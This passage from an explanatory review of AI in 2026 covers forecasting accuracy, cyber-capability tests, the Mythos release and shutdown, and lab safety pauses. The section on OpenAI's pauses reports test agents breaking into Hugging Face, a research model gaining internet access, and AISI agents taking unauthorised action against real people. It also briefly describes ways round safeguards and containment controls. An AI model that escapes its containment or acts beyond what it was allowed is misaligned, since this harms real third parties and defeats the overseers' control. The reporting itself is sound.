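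*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round, held in November, in which again no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work on one task, the analysis of a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Models with similar benchmark averages can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

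Hong and colleagues suggest that the economic effect may come in steps. If a report is two-thirds right, a person still has to find and fix the rest, which can take much of the time that AI saved. Once a model is reliable enough, the person can hand over the whole task. Epoch AI has removed one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If other employers have the same experience, a forecaster who extends today's slow economic trend could miss a sudden change.

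The test covers one small organisation whose staff wrote the tasks and judged the answers. Research and design demand more judgement than many office jobs, so models might do better elsewhere. But models failed these tasks in the same year that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a single forecast of "AI capability" could not have been right about both.

### Gaps in the record of progress

Forecasts that extend a trend also depend on the quality of past measurements. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but decided that the public data could not support a forecast. He instead published *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the data covering 62 systems up to 12 August 2026.

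Costa wanted to relate the computing power used to train a system to the length of task it can finish, but only seven of the 62 systems have public figures for both. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, rarely disclose training compute. It is missing for 19 of the 27 closed models in the sample, including all those from 2026. All 35 models with downloadable weights have compute estimates, but none has a METR time horizon. Filling the gaps with averages would be misleading, because which figures are missing depends on which companies withhold them.

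A second difficulty is that the tests change. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its original tasks and its larger set. When one system's horizon was twice another's on the old tasks, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new ones. Joining the two series without adjusting them would therefore distort the apparent rate of progress. Costa estimates that a researcher would need about 31 systems measured both ways to detect a 10% distortion reliably.

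The evidence also comes from very few sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in the audit (73%). A flaw in its tasks could skew all 52 in the same direction, so they are much less informative than 52 results from independent groups. Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as it would be if fewer than two sources had contributed equally.

Costa's sample of models is incomplete, and he chose it partly for the analysis he had hoped to do. Forecasters who plot time horizons against release dates don't need compute figures, so the first gap he found does not affect them, but the other two do. He accepts that forecasting is still possible if the forecaster states which test and version a date refers to and how uncertain the links between versions are.

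The audit is a good reason to distrust forecasts that name a particular month for human-level AI, but it does not explain the forecasting misses of 2026. Errors in FrontierMath could not plausibly account for the gap between 94% and 32%, and a mathematical proof does not depend on a benchmark's scale.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI now forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters, at least on ordinary questions about politics, sport and business. Most AI forecasting systems are general language models inside a program that guides them through research, assigns parts of the work to other copies of the model and combines their answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a system from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that colds in the United States will become half as common by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212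 sources, cost $8 and gave an estimate of 7%. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best AI systems, or bots, with a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Period | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
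| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports the scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. The best individual forecasters were still people, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The quality of the bots on a team also mattered more than their number, as a team of all 274 scored −12.

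A bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Metaculus users then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was in first place by 20 August, and when the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two positions. Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds one of the systems.

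The evidence from another comparison is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the leading systems were probably level with superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system scored slightly higher than the superforecasters, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least that large in the system's favor would still appear about 41% of the time.

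Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions, such as whether a given July will be the warmest on record, can be answered with just a database, while clients bring harder problems with little data. It adds that some questions came with a prediction-market price, which a system could repeat, and that nobody has shown whether the top systems do more than that. *The copier line* checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that 442 did worse than the market price they had seen and none demonstrably did better.

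Copying market prices would not explain the Metaculus results as easily, and those prices are good forecasts. But if the AI systems mostly copy prices, they will be least useful on questions that have no market. They have also had trouble with conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago and found that AI did significantly worse on such questions. The specialists he spoke to think AI has improved but is still behind top superforecasters.

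It is also unclear whether AI can forecast AI progress. Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field where forecasting methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, though some of the experts he consulted don't think there is a special problem. AI and human forecasters gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2026, which suggests one way they go wrong. One solution in 26 years is about 4% a year, so 5% would have been a sensible estimate if people were still the only ones working on the problems.

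Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China are to agree a treaty to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He declined to trust those forecasts and did not give up hope of a treaty, partly because AI experts have been better than superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

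## How laboratories, agencies and researchers reacted to the advances of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Over the next eight months AI developers, governments and fields of research changed their plans because of what new models could do. Some were reacting to events they had not expected, while others were taking precautions they had already planned.

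### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another had been in widely used video software for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times without catching it. The developers had fixed both before Anthropic described them.

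Anthropic limited access to the model because attackers could have used it to exploit software flaws that nobody had fixed yet. It also expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, so it wanted to give the people who maintain important software a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

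Some people suspected that claims about Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and on this skill Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). On that trend, a model this good would have arrived around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was about three months ahead.

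Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

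Whether Mythos was a surprise depends on what a forecaster had been watching. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already made a marked jump in February. The commentator thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was on trend for its size, but that developers' renewed ability to make models larger effectively broke the trend. If so, a forecaster would have needed to predict a change in how developers build models, which extrapolating past scores does not reveal.

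### A general release, withdrawn after three days

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block dangerous uses. Nine weeks later it decided that its safeguards were ready, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when separate AI filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing's members got Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters.

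Anthropic had therefore planned the June release, but not the shutdown that followed. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

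According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in describing the problem as small. But its launch announcement had said that completely preventing such workarounds was probably impossible, so the discovery of a narrow one should not have surprised anyone who had read it.

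In late June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It then lifted the controls, and Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic agreed to let the government test models before release and to share information about misuse (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Someone who knew all of Anthropic's plans at the start of June would have predicted the launch date correctly but wrongly expected people to have access to the model for most of the rest of the month.

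### Tests that lasted months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which began as the British taskforce of 2023, measures how well models can attack simulated computer networks that it calls ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended company network that AISI estimates would take 20 hours of skilled human work to take over. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. A third, Zero Energy, has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

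| Reported | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
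| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 |

AISI's trend estimates went out of date almost as fast. In November 2025 it calculated that the length of cybersecurity task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, or increasing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not measure precisely how long a task these models could complete, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

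AISI correctly predicted that it would need a harder test but badly overestimated how long that test would last. In April, its researchers warned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that undefended test networks would stop distinguishing the best models, and they promised harder ones. The harder test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

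In this test, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. The cost of the median successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

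Some tests remain too hard for the models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

### The warning of June and the attacks of autumn

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in cybersecurity. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. The alliance made this forecast without defining what would count as a transformation.

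Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but that a comparable rise in attacks had not appeared by September. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, described much the same position in early November, although developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

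Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both November reports may be right, because organisations often discover and report attacks late, and AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total hardly changes. If the rise started in September, the alliance's estimate of "months" was about right.

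But the NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access. They were not using anything like Zero Energy's winners. Restricting the strongest models does little to prevent such attacks and only delays the spread of stronger ones. In July AISI found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. If that gap held, anyone would be able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview some time between August and November. AISI warned, however, that its estimate did not show whether open models would match the latest jump in capability as quickly.

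The NCSC raised its warning again after the Zero Energy results. Its publication *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI models has changed the risks for every organisation, including those that attackers previously had no reason to target.

### Pauses at OpenAI and a delay at Anthropic

OpenAI twice interrupted its own work in late summer. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, in an incident OpenAI called a "warning shot".

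The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes the company made. Its largest training runs now have no live internet connection, its strongest models continually test the containment for gaps, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

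These pauses were reactions, because a company that had fully planned for an agent escaping its test environment would have built the barriers before training began. Other organisations were similarly unprepared. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. AISI discovered that agents in one of its routine evaluations had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it then tightened the security of its testing.

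Anthropic's decision in November looks more like a precaution. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably models act as their developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. That may be true of any single incident, but those across the industry over the summer probably affected what seemed prudent.

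The six-week delay may achieve little by itself. The AI Futures Project modelled its effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. This is presumably in part because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its rivals have not stopped. A forecaster should therefore move the expected release of Anthropic's next model back by weeks, but hardly change any estimate of when AI will reach a given level of capability.

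### What the safety frameworks had foreseen

Developers had written rules for dangerous models well before 2026. The framework that OpenAI revised in April 2025 included a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model would reach if, for example, it could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI considers that its Zero Energy results support the rating. The framework had described the capability more than a year before a model had it.

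They had done less to decide what should happen next. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards a "Critical" model would need, and its rule was to halt development until it had. By September 2026 it was describing the safeguards it had built for Astra. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through this safeguard, and OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch some of those.

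In its April plan, Anthropic also anticipated the main problem of how to release a useful model without arming attackers, but it did not plan for the possibility that a government might disagree with its judgement. Anthropic wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A company can't create such a process in its own framework, so the order of 12 June would have been hard to prepare for even with better forecasts of the technology.

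### Mathematicians, computer scientists and a crowded archive

Researchers in mathematics had no comparable plan for the results AI began to produce in 2026, and their accounts mostly describe a change in how people and AI divide the work. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a decades-old problem about the shortest way to connect all the points in a network. Their algorithm finds the answer without relying on chance, in time proportional to the size of the network. They wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, and named the model they used as GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked, simplified and clarified the work themselves, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson relates in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

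People can also take part earlier. Google DeepMind announced in December that a team of AI agents had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the proofs of the main theorems, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

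Aaronson says using AI like this has become standard in theoretical computer science. In a blog post of 25 November, he described an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu on quantum proofs that would have been one of the best results of 2025, but which he had almost forgotten within days of its appearance. He was struggling to keep up with new results, while language researchers had worried in 2022 about running out of problems. Aaronson is one well-informed observer, and most mathematicians may have seen less change. Far more of the new mathematics preprints that Epoch AI counted in August acknowledged using AI than credited it with a substantial contribution, which suggests many mathematicians were using it for smaller jobs.

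Monthly submissions to arXiv, where scientists in many fields post papers before formal review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the limit a stopgap and reported that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The limit was a response to a gradual rise that anyone could have followed month by month.

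The preprint server's author cap didn't reduce total submissions. They rose by another 4% in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap affects only people who would have submitted three or more papers, and co-authors can presumably take turns submitting. It may still have helped by stopping a few people from posting papers in bulk, but the monthly total cannot show this.

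### Cryptography

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods based on geometric problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems with a special structure, and the attack's running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers would want. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

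Cryptographers could respond quickly because they already had people and procedures for judging such claims. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American lattice-based standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it also remained confident in them.

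That move had been planned long before as a precaution. In 2016 NIST began looking for methods that could withstand quantum computers, and it published the first standards in 2024. The planners were worried about quantum computers, not about AI finding better mathematics, but their preparations proved useful for both. AI developers had also told the American government about weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and officials urged a faster switch, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's NCSC said these unpublished findings were separate from the lattice results, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The unpublished findings are a reason to leave the old methods sooner, while the lattice results are a reason to examine the replacements more carefully.

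Agencies had planned less for the research itself. *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography work and let only a small team continue it in coordination with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.
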